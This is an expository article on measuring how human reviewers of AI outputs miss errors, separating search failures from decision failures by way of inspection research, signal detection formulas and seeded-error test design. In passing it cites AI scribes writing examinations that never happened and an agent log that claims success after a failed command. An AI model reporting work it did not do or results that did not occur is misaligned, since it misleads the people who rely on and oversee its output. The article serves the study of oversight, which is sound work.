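# Separating search failures from decision failures when people review AI outputs for errors

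## How inspection research separates missing an error from misjudging it

People who rely on AI systems for serious work usually have a person review the output before it is used. A doctor signs a clinical note that software drafted, a programmer approves generated code, or an engineer reads the log of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks) before accepting its result. Errors get past these reviewers in two ways. In a *search failure*, the reviewer never notices the erroneous item, or never examines or tests what would reveal the error. In a *decision failure*, the reviewer sees the erroneous item or the revealing evidence but wrongly accepts the item. Human factors researchers, who study how people perform at work, have measured the two separately since the 1970s, first in factories and later in aircraft hangars, airports and hospitals.

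A wrong dose shows the difference between missing an error and misjudging it. AI scribes are programs that turn a consultation into a written record. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test of one on simulated medication histories, with video of the session as input. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, about 2%, including a strength of 145 mg that it recorded as 160 mg. Suppose two reviewers check a summary containing this error, each with a photograph of the medicine packet on the screen. One reads the diagnosis and the plan, skips the medication list and signs. The other reads "160 mg", sees 145 mg on the packet, assumes the pharmacy has switched to another make, finds the dose plausible and signs.

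The first reviewer needs help looking at the medication list, perhaps a slower pace or a fixed order of lines to tick off. A refresher course in pharmacology wouldn't help with a line the reviewer never read. The second reviewer has already read the line, so a coloured mark beside it would add little, but a rule that every mismatch with the packet goes back to the patient might help. A manager who counts only the errors that got through sees two identical misses and has no basis for choosing between these remedies.

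### Five functions of inspection

Colin Drury, a human factors engineer at the University at Buffalo, developed the analysis that most of this research uses. In *Human Factors and Ergonomics Audits*, Drury and Dempsey divide any inspection into five functions, each with its own correct outcome and its own errors. They use "indication" for anything an inspector notices that might be a defect. The last column below applies the scheme to an AI-drafted clinical note.

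| Function | What should happen | Typical errors | Example in a drafted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The inspector has the training, procedure and working tools | Faulty equipment, inadequate knowledge | The reviewer does not know the clinic's rules for recording doses |
| Present | The right item reaches the inspector in a fit state | Wrong item, badly presented item | The draft arrives without the transcript |
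| Search | The inspector locates every indication | An indication missed, or forgotten before the decision | The reviewer skips the medication list |
| Decision | The inspector measures each indication against a standard and classifies it | Wrong classification, wrong verdict | The reviewer reads the wrong dose and passes it |
| Respond | The inspector acts on the verdict | Wrong action after a right verdict | The reviewer spots the error and forgets to correct it |

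Most inspection errors occur in search and decision. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, say this is because those two functions depend on the individual inspector's abilities, whereas the others are largely mechanical. The mechanical functions also fail at times. Drury and Dempsey mention surgeons who mark the wrong leg for amputation, and aircraft inspectors who save their write-ups for the end and forget some of the defects they found.

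The order of the functions also matters, because the later functions can't act on an indication that was missed. Drury and Dempsey report that inspectors locate only about half of all defects in visual inspection. For the decision stage, they cite a 1997 study of aircraft inspection in which inspectors disagreed widely about what to do with the indications they had. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues put typical error rates across inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, with rates near one in a thousand only for very simple accept-or-reject tasks.

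### The flat-glass study

Drury tested the separation between search and decision in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975), a study of inspectors who looked for faults in flat glass. One experiment measured search alone by having inspectors locate known defects in sheets of glass. In another, which required no search, inspectors looked directly at a small round dot and judged only whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury used both sets of results to fix the parameters of a combined model, then used the model to predict inspectors' performance in the factory.

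The design tests the theory to some extent, because measurements from two artificial tasks would have predicted performance on the real task poorly if searching and judging worked differently in isolation. See and colleagues call the model a powerful predictor of overall performance, and report that later fits to airport baggage screening gave correlations above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets. Drury is a co-author of that assessment and of much of the later work. The baggage studies also inferred the two stages from response times, which is weaker evidence than testing each stage by itself.

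### The chance of catching an error

Let S be the chance that the reviewer finds an error in search, and D the chance that the reviewer, having found it, judges it correctly. Then

chance of catching an error = S × D

If a reviewer with S = 0.60 and D = 0.80 checks work containing 100 errors, they find 60 and reject 48 of those. Of the 52 errors that escape, 40 are search failures and 12 are decision failures. The weaker stage limits how much improving the other can help, so training this reviewer to judge perfectly would raise the number of errors caught only from 48 to 60, while perfect search would raise it to 80.

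Real inspectors vary along both dimensions, as video recordings showed in the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Twelve experienced airline inspectors each spent two days on ten tasks. In one task they looked for cracks running out from under rivet heads in test panels, and marked each one they found. The researchers then went through the tapes rivet by rivet. If an inspector paused and moved the flashlight or their head for another view, the researchers counted the decision stage as begun. A cracked rivet that the inspector passed without such a pause was a search failure, and one that the inspector examined and left unmarked was a decision failure. (A quick glance counts as a search failure under this rule; radiology researchers, who record eye movements, set apart a *recognition failure*,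 in which the eyes rest on the error too briefly for it to register.)

Eleven inspectors had usable tape. They located between 44% and 69% of the cracks, and their correct decisions on located cracks ran from 44% to 100%. Four of them show the spread:

| Inspector | S | D | Sound rivets called cracked, of those examined | Share of cracks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
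| 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Inspectors 2 and 5 searched about equally well, but Inspector 5 caught more than twice as many cracks. The FAA report concludes that every inspector needed help with search, but only a few, especially Inspector 2, needed help with decisions. Judged by overall scores alone, Inspector 2 would have seemed to need more of the same training as everyone else.

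The last column roughly equals S × D, but this does not confirm the model. When a researcher measures D on the same errors that the inspector found, S × D equals the overall catch rate by arithmetic. S × D is a real prediction when D comes from a separate test, as in the glass study, and that prediction depends on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the stages are independent, so that an error's chance of being found (S) has no bearing on its chance of being judged correctly (D). But errors that are easy to see may well be easy to judge too. Suppose half the errors are blatant, with S and D both at 0.9, and half are subtle, with S at 0.3 and D at 0.5. Separate tests of the two stages would give averages of 0.6 and 0.7, which predict that reviewers catch 42% of errors. They would actually catch 48%, because the errors that reach the decision stage are mostly the easy ones. Calculating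 S and D separately for each type of error removes much of this bias.

*Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) calculated the best settings for a combined search and decision task and found that the best choice for one stage did not depend on the other. Ten people who then did the task showed some of that independence, but they also often used cruder rules, such as always stopping after one scan of the item or rejecting everything suspicious they found. A person who handles each stage sensibly on its own may therefore do worse when the two are combined, in which case separate tests would overrate that person.

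The model also assumes that search comes before decision. Inspectors in the FAA study could dismiss a mark as a scratch, go on looking at the same rivet and then decide there was a crack after all. The researchers could not count such loops from the tapes, so they scored only the final outcome for each rivet.

Finally, the simple equation treats errors one at a time. On the study's Boeing 737, all twelve inspectors reported a crack that had severed a frame. Only three reported another crack about five inches above it, though it was three-quarters of an inch long and plainly visible. Some had probably stopped looking. At least one moved on, saying "There's no sense in looking around here any more", since the whole frame would need repair anyway. A reviewer who finds one glaring mistake in a paragraph and sends the draft back may likewise leave the rest unchecked. A test that scores each error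 separately would then record the remaining errors as search failures, even though the reviewer had made a reasonable choice to stop.

S and D depend on the task as well as the person. In *Integrating human factors models into statistical quality control* (1978), Drury wrote that inspection errors in general change with the quality of the incoming items, the complexity of the item, the type of fault and the standard in force. A reviewer's S on short summaries is therefore weak evidence of their S on a long agent log.

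### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

D alone gives an incomplete picture of judgment. Inspectors 5 and 6 both have a D of 1.00. Inspector 5 never called a sound rivet cracked. Inspector 6 called every examined rivet cracked, sound or not, and so showed no ability at the decision stage to tell the two apart. (Some of those calls may have been requests for a closer test with instruments, which is a sensible use of caution if the instruments are at hand.)

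Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, describes a judge's performance with two numbers. Each item gives the judge some impression of wrongness. Flawed items tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the judge has to set a cut-off and reject whatever lies above it. Rejecting a flawed item is a *hit*, and accepting one is a *miss*. Rejecting a sound item is a *false alarm*, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart the two ranges are, and the *criterion*, written c, is the position of the cut-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to people overseeing AI recommendations, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because they have become better at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones or because they have become more suspicious,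 and that a single accuracy score cannot separate the two.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a checking task. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong statements and 20% of the right ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which makes d′ about 1.68 and c exactly 0. A criterion of zero is neutral: the reviewer leans neither towards accepting nor towards rejecting.

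Another reviewer might catch only 50% of the errors and raise false alarms on just under 5% of the sound statements. That reviewer's sensitivity is also 1.68, but the criterion is 0.84, so the reviewer needs much more evidence before saying "wrong". A third, with 95% hits and 50% false alarms, has the same sensitivity and a criterion of −0.84. All three distinguish wrong statements from sound ones equally well. Better reference material or training might raise their sensitivity, whereas changing their instructions or incentives could be enough to bring their criteria together. *Good Practices in Visual Inspection* (Drury and Watson, 2002) gives a rule of thumb that a sensitivity below 2 means relatively poor reliability and one above 3 is good, so all three reviewers are relatively unreliable.

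*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, because a candidate who objects to everything gets full marks. The test therefore also needs true statements, preferably including some surprising ones. In a small test, a reviewer may catch every error, such as ten out of ten, which gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 10.5/11, or 0.95.

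The right criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* varied both factors while ten people accepted or rejected computer-generated images of chips based on the numbers printed on them. In the best-fitting model, people weighed expected gains but showed "sluggish beta", the tendency to move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

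All of this describes the decision stage. Drury and Dempsey complain that researchers have at times misapplied signal detection theory to inspection as a whole, which lumps search failures together with wrong decisions. If the reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms examines only 60% of the statements, right and wrong alike, the hit rate over the whole document falls to 48% and the false alarm rate to 12%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of 1.12 and a criterion of 0.61, which make the reviewer look like a weak judge who is too reluctant to flag errors. A supervisor might respond by asking for more suspicion, which would bring more false alarms on the statements the reviewer does examine and leave 40% of the errors still unexamined.

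### From surfaces to meaning

A flaw in glass has a location, and the inspector can judge it from the sheet alone. An error in text, code or an agent log is usually a mismatch between one statement and something else. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, two of which wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. A sentence about an examination looks the same whether or not the examination took place. In these notes it is wrong because the doctor and patient spoke by telephone, a fact the note may record far from that sentence or not at all. Similarly, the closing line of a log may report success when a command failed several hundred lines earlier, making the report false.

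Reviewers can detect some errors only by checking a source outside the document. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a patient's record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The false reason was medically ordinary, and a reviewer could not have found the error by reading the summary closely.

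This changes what it means to find an error. If a competent reader can recognise the mistake from the line itself, as with a dose a hundred times too high, reading the line completes the search, and accepting it is a decision failure. If only a record, source file or test can expose the mistake, the search is complete when the reviewer has that evidence in view. If a reviewer reads every word, including the false reason for the dose increase, but never opens the record, that is a search failure. Search and decision are harder to separate here than in glass inspection, though, since people often leave a source unopened because the claim looks plausible.

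*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates this kind of search, with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked AI drafts containing deliberately planted errors against company financial statements, and it could look up only a set number of lines. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It judged correctly wherever it checked, so D was effectively 1 and every miss was a search failure. People will not judge as accurately, but the experiment shows how S can depend on the sources a reviewer consults, even when the reviewer is looking at the right passage throughout.

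Drury and Dempsey distinguish visual search from *procedural search*, in which the inspector works through a list of things to examine. For example, before a flight in a light aircraft, the inspector draws a little fuel from the lowest point of the line and checks it for drops of water, which looking at the wing would not reveal. Running a program on an awkward input is also a procedural search.

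Sometimes the reviewer has no access to the evidence needed to find an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect them. In Drury's terms, a missing transcript or an incomplete log is a failure of the "present" function, so blaming the reviewer's attention would lead to the wrong fix.

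The standard for the decision is also harder to define than the permitted size of a dot. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is full agreement). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached a kappa of 0.66. Human reviewers without a shared standard may also disagree, and a test would then count their disagreement about the standard as a decision failure.

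Omissions differ most from flaws in a glass sheet, since they leave no mark to find. They made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, argues that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* likewise calls missing information harder to detect than invented content. Fox and colleagues found that AI models asked to score a flawed note against an error-free version did little better than chance on omissions, but much better on added or altered facts. Detection improved when the procedure first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note, which replaces an open-ended search with a step-by-step one. It is less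 clear whether people have the same weakness, since physicians in a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors.

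## Building a review test with known errors

Nobody can calculate S or D from ordinary work, because unnoticed errors are not recorded. A tester therefore gives reviewers items whose errors are already known and compares their reports with an answer key. Most of the effort goes into the key, because reviewers lose marks for correct reports if the key is wrong.

### What counts as an error

The tester has to decide what evidence reviewers will check each statement against. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) is a study of how researchers test software that detects false statements in AI text. It notes that evidence may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undecided, and that a statement can be true without support in the source. Suppose a drafted note says that a patient takes metformin twice a day. She does, but in the consultation she said only that she takes metformin. The statement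 is an error if the note must contain only what was said in the consultation, but correct if it only has to be true. The tester should tell reviewers which standard applies.

Each error then needs an entry that states what is wrong, where it is and what exposes it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes good examples. One error changed a paper's claimed speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold, while the results still gave 2.25. Another reversed a statement that the training and test data did not overlap, while a later section still described separate sets. In both cases, anyone who doubts the answer key can check it against the same document.

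The entry should also grade how blatant the error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with about 180 planted errors in each of two collections of scientific papers. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, so an overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors the tester chose. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) looked at major and minor errors separately in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a trial with 607 human reviewers at the medical journal BMJ.

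### Natural and seeded errors

The errors can be natural ones, which an AI system made in normal use, or *seeded errors*, which the tester plants. Natural errors are realistic, but according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. *HalluPeer* (2026) examined 1,161 peer reviews from a machine learning conference and found invented claims in 20 of them, or one in 58. At that rate, experts would have to check about 4,600 items to assemble a test with 80 natural errors.

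A collection of natural errors is also biased, because it contains only errors that somebody found. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The natural bugs, which human raters had already caught, were typically easier for people to spot than the bugs that OpenAI paid programmers to insert. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

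Seeded errors can also be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seeded ten psychology papers with 100 errors to test AI review systems, and had to discard the first set because the systems caught them so easily. Seeded text may also read oddly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI model to write contradictions into papers and asked people to rate how naturally 50 of them read. The ratings were lower for how well the altered passages flowed.

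Unrealistic errors distort the diagnosis as well as the overall score. A clumsy sentence attracts attention, so the test overstates S. If an error is one that only a specialist could recognise, and reviewers never meet such errors at work, the test understates D. Both lead the manager to blame judgment too much and search too little. Errors in places where the AI seldom goes wrong have the opposite effect, because experienced reviewers may have sensibly learned to skip those places.

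McAleese and colleagues took two precautions. They asked the programmers to confirm that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that this was difficult for small models. A tester with fewer resources can mix altered and unaltered drafts and ask colleagues who won't take the test to guess which are which. If they guess well, the planted errors need rewriting.

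Belikova and Rykov describe a compromise in which the tester sets up conditions that lead the AI to make mistakes on its own. For instance, a tester could give an AI scribe a transcript with a page missing, then give the reviewer the AI's draft and the complete transcript. The resulting errors have the AI's own style, but they all come from one cause and so over-represent one kind of mistake.

Belikova and Rykov warn that results on artificial errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones. In *HalluPeer*, however, a software detector trained only on artificial errors found all 20 natural ones, while wrongly flagging 22% of the sound cases. This is only modest reassurance about tests of people, because the result covers just 20 natural errors and the reviewer was a machine.

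### Sound items and the share of faulty ones

Reviewers can raise a score based only on hits by flagging more items, so the test also needs items that the tester knows to be sound. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors. Litvak had not established what other errors the papers contained, so the rest of the comments could be real discoveries or false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include invented problems.

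The sound items need checking too. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave 35 readers a test with 10 cancers and 20 cancer-free cases. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and at least two senior radiologists had agreed on normal findings for the cancer-free cases over two rounds of screening. On average, the readers flagged 63% of the cancers but also 32% of the cancer-free cases. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, which is poor by Drury and Watson's rule of thumb.

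A third of the cases in that test contained cancer, far more than in real screening. Testers raise the share because a realistic one would require thousands of items, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Lewis and colleagues told the readers that cancers were more common than usual but not how many there were. Reviewers who know the number can stop once they reach it. For the same reason, the number of errors should vary between documents. Litvak's papers each contained exactly ten, which human reviewers might have noticed. Putting at most one error in most documents also keeps reviewers from finding one error and stopping before they reach the others.

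### Place and reason

A reviewer who rejects a faulty output for the wrong reason has not found the error. Suppose a reviewer finds the errors in 30% of the faulty drafts and rejects those drafts, then rejects 20% of the remaining drafts, faulty or not, because of their tone. If the tester records only acceptance and rejection, this reviewer's catch rate appears to be 44%, which is the 30% really caught plus 20% of the other 70%. The tester could tell from the 20% false alarm rate that something was wrong, but not which rejections were real catches.

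Reviewers should therefore mark the location of each suspected error and state what is wrong. Radiology tests often require readers to mark locations. Lewis and colleagues' readers had to locate and rate every suspected lesion, so the researchers could report separately how often readers flagged a patient with cancer and how often they flagged the cancer itself. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes localisation ROC, a standard analysis for such tests that takes the reported location into account when counting hits.

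The tester then has to decide how precise a mark must be. *Finding cancer in mammograms*, an experiment on whether radiologists can detect a cancer without knowing where it is, counted a mouse click as correct only if it fell on or inside the lesion's boundary. Many of the "incorrect" clicks were close to the boundary, so the strict rule understated what the radiologists knew. Errors in text have even vaguer boundaries, because one person might mark the wrong number and another the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov scored each person's marks on 154 AI outputs against the majority's, and the average was 0.65 out of 1 for shared characters but only 0.29 for identical boundaries.

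It makes sense, then, to accept any mark that touches the faulty passage, provided the reviewer's reason matches the key. Requiring a matching reason also prevents reviewers from scoring by highlighting an entire page. McAleese and colleagues similarly gave a critique credit for a planted bug only if it described that particular bug. The programmers wrote a description of each bug when they inserted it, and raters who had such a description agreed more often about which critiques were better.

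A mark in the right place with the wrong reason is also informative. If a reviewer marks a dose because it lacks a unit but does not object to the wrong number, the reviewer had the number in view and accepted it, which makes this a decision failure. The drawback of asking for reasons is that it probably makes people read more carefully than they do at work.

### Errors that are absent from the page

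In *From Process to Evidence*, a paper on the rules for lawyers who use AI in New York, Williams (2026) separates errors of *commission*, which are present in the output, from errors of *omission*. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation or a misquoted source against a legal database. If the draft leaves out a binding precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Williams argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save, so reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle".

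That is too strong for some omissions. Litvak deleted statements from one paper that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer knows that such papers should contain these disclosures and can ask for them without repeating the study, but no AI system asked. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors in the test, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

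A test made up only of false statements would therefore be easier than real review. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences, and the evaluation found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. A test that copied this mix would have more than two omissions for every invention. Users' complaints are a less reliable guide, because people can report only the omissions they notice. Still, in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries mentioned missing information more often than inventions.

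Omissions need their own place on the answer form because there is no passage to mark. The answer key should list each missing fact and how a reviewer could have learned of it. Reviewers can find some omissions with a checklist of what the document should contain, but they can find others only by comparing the document with its source, which the tester then has to supply.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

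*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a 2025 paper by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine, describes a test of this general kind on doctors. Patients increasingly write to their doctors through a website, or portal, and AI systems draft the replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before a simulated send. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed those errors.

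Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Only five to seven of the 20 physicians dealt adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only five flagged the problem with the child's reply. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

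Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Subtracting them from those who missed the error leaves four to eight physicians per draft who changed something but left the error in. They must have read at least part of the draft, but someone who rewrites the greeting may not have read the line about the medicine. Edits are also a poor measure of false alarms, because physicians reword sound drafts to suit their own style.

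### How many errors and reviewers are enough

If reviewers catch a share p of n errors, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the child with ketoacidosis, p is 0.25 and n is 20, so the interval runs from 6% to 44%. For an error that seven physicians caught, it runs from 14% to 56%. The results are therefore weak evidence that one of these errors is harder to catch than the other. A margin of plus or minus ten percentage points requires about 80 judgments if the catch rate is near 30%, and nearly 100 if it is near 50%. The formula is unreliable with only a few errors. If a reviewer misses all four, for example, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

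Eighty judgments may not be enough if they come from twenty physicians who all saw the same four errors. The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but these all depend on which four errors were chosen, and a different four might have been much easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the share of programmers who dealt with a hidden defect in an AI agent's code ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

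To see how much this matters, suppose that reviewers catch 30% of errors on average, that the catch rate varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that it varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15. With E errors and R reviewers who each see every error, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(0.20²/E + 0.15²/R + 0.15/(E × R))

where the last term covers the luck of individual judgments.

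| Seeded errors | Reviewers | Judgments | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | ±22 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | ±20 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±12 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | ±9 |

Ten times as many reviewers barely narrow the margin if there are only four errors, but ten times as many errors cut it by more than half. For a group of about 20 reviewers, 20 errors is a reasonable minimum and 40 is better. The two standard deviations are guesses, and a tester should replace them with figures from a pilot. Two studies of AI reviewers already allow for such clustering. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* calculates its intervals by randomly resampling whole papers, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* groups its results by error.

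A diagnosis of one reviewer can use only that person's answers. With 50 errors and a catch rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 points. Measuring the stages separately takes more errors, because only the errors that the reviewer found give information about D. If the reviewer finds 30 of the 50 and judges 80% of those correctly, D has a margin of error of 14 points. Before-and-after comparisons need even more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%, a tester needs about 160 independent judgments in each condition.

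### What a catch rate leaves open

A larger test would narrow the interval around the catch rate, but it wouldn't separate the two kinds of failure. A catch rate of 30% fixes only the product of S and D. It does imply that neither can be below 0.30, since the other can't exceed 1. Within that limit very different reviewers fit the same result, and the same remedy would affect them very differently:

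| S | D | Caught now | Caught if search failures halve | Caught if decision failures halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% | 65% | 30% |

A manager who chose a remedy from the catch rate alone might more than double that rate or not improve it at all. Having reviewers mark where they see an error and write down their reasons makes the catch rate more trustworthy, but it rarely helps explain the misses, because a reviewer who accepts a faulty draft usually leaves no mark and gives no reason.

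The physicians' catch rates of 25% to 35% are likewise compatible with all the explanations suggested for their misses. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound, and Medical Economics also mentions fatigue from heavy workloads. Either could make a physician skim past the faulty line, which would lower S. Another suggestion is functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer from the AI keeps the physician from considering other diagnoses. That would lower D, since a physician could read every symptom in the message about the child and still settle for a stomach virus.

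## Separating the two failures without eye tracking

In the study of patient messages, the researchers could easily have added a step after the simulated send. They could have reopened the reply about the child, pointed to the advice on stomach viruses and asked each physician whether it suited the symptoms. A physician who now objected had probably skimmed past the problem the first time. One who still approved had misjudged the advice, and reading more slowly would not have helped.

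This is a *cued test*, and it needs no equipment. Two other procedures from inspection research also need none. One tests search and judgment as separate tasks, and the other measures how the catch rate grows with time.

### The cued test

The procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewer checks the test documents in the ordinary way, with no hint that a retest will follow.
2. The tester compares the reviewer's marks with the answer key and lists the errors that the reviewer missed.
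3. The tester shuffles these errors together with at least as many decoys, which are sound passages that the reviewer also accepted.
4. The tester points to each passage in turn and asks whether it is wrong and, if so, why.

Suppose a reviewer catches 48 of 100 errors, and recognises 32 of the other 52 when the tester points to them. With a pointer to every error from the start, this reviewer would presumably have judged 80 correctly, so D is 0.80. The catch rate is S × D, which gives

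S = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60

The reviewer therefore found 60 errors and wrongly accepted 12 of them. The 52 misses consist of 40 search failures and 12 decision failures.

The reviewer failed to recognise 20 errors in the retest, not 12. On this calculation, the reviewer never noticed the other 8 during the original review and would have accepted them even if they had. These 8 count as search failures, but better search alone would not catch them. Software that directed the reviewer's eyes to every error could therefore help them catch at most 32 more errors.

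The split into 40 and 12 also depends on the assumption that the two stages are independent. If the reviewer had noticed all 20 unrecognised errors and accepted them, there would be 32 search failures and 20 decision failures. If the reviewer had noticed none of them, all 52 misses would be search failures. Reporting this range along with the estimate shows how uncertain the split is.

At half a minute per passage, a test with 52 errors and 52 decoys takes only 52 minutes. But its estimates for one person are rough. With 50 seeded errors instead of 100, the 95% margin on S is about 15 percentage points. The passages also can't be reused with the same reviewer, who now knows where the errors are, and anyone who expects a retest may read the next batch more carefully than usual.

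### Two biases

When a tester points to a sentence, people assume there is a reason, so they look harder for a fault than they would at work and object on weaker grounds. This makes D too high and S too low, so the manager mistakes some decision failures for search failures.

The decoys show how large the effect is. Suppose the reviewer in the example also calls 30% of the decoys wrong. If they are just as likely to object to errors they can't recognise, about 9 of the 32 recoveries were lucky guesses, leaving 23 real ones. D falls to 0.71 and S rises to 0.67, which gives 33 search failures and 19 decision failures.

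That correction treats every objection as either knowledge or a guess. Signal detection theory treats suspicion as a matter of degree, so pointing to a passage lowers the reviewer's cut-off and they object on weaker suspicion. Suppose the reviewer objected to only 10% of the sound passages in the ordinary review. On the theory's standard assumptions, D at the reviewer's usual cut-off is then about 0.58 and S is about 0.83. This reverses the diagnosis, because 17 of the misses are now search failures and 35 are decision failures.

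A tester should therefore distrust the result if reviewers object to decoys much more often than they object to sound text in ordinary review. Using several decoys for each error and telling reviewers that most passages are sound may help. Counting an objection only when the reviewer's reason matches the answer key removes lucky guesses, but doesn't correct for the lower cut-off for objecting.

The other bias works in the opposite direction, making S look too high. It arises when a tester divides the average catch rate by the average D, because errors that are easy to find also tend to be easy to judge. In the earlier half-and-half mixture of blatant errors (S and D both 0.9) and subtle ones (S 0.3, D 0.5), reviewers catch 48% of errors, and the true average S is 0.60. A perfect cued test would give an average D of 0.70, so the tester would estimate S as 0.48/0.70, or 0.69. The tester would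 then report 31 search failures and 21 decision failures per 100 errors, when the true numbers are 40 and 12.

Dividing within each group solves the problem here. For the blatant errors, 0.81/0.90 gives 0.90, and for the subtle ones, 0.15/0.50 gives 0.30. This is another reason to grade the errors in the answer key. The two biases can't be relied on to cancel out, because their sizes are unrelated.

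### Errors that need outside evidence

Some errors can be detected only by checking an outside source, as with the false reason for the higher dose of diabetes medication. Pointing to the passage isn't enough in these cases, because a clinician may reread the sentence without opening the record. The tester should then put the relevant line of the record beside the sentence and ask again. A reviewer who objects only at this point missed the error because they hadn't checked the record. If the reviewer still accepts the sentence, this is a decision failure. The tester should also put a line of the record beside each decoy, or the presence of a source will reveal which sentence is wrong.

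For an omission, the tester can instead point to a line in the source, such as a patient's mention of an allergy, and ask whether the note should include it. Lines that the note rightly left out can serve as decoys.

### A warning without a location

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran something close to a cued test on 146 people, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a Java code change of about 140 lines that contained one of two security flaws. One flaw allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack where someone types database commands into an input field. The other let users enter a negative quantity and gain from it. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type it was or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

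| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
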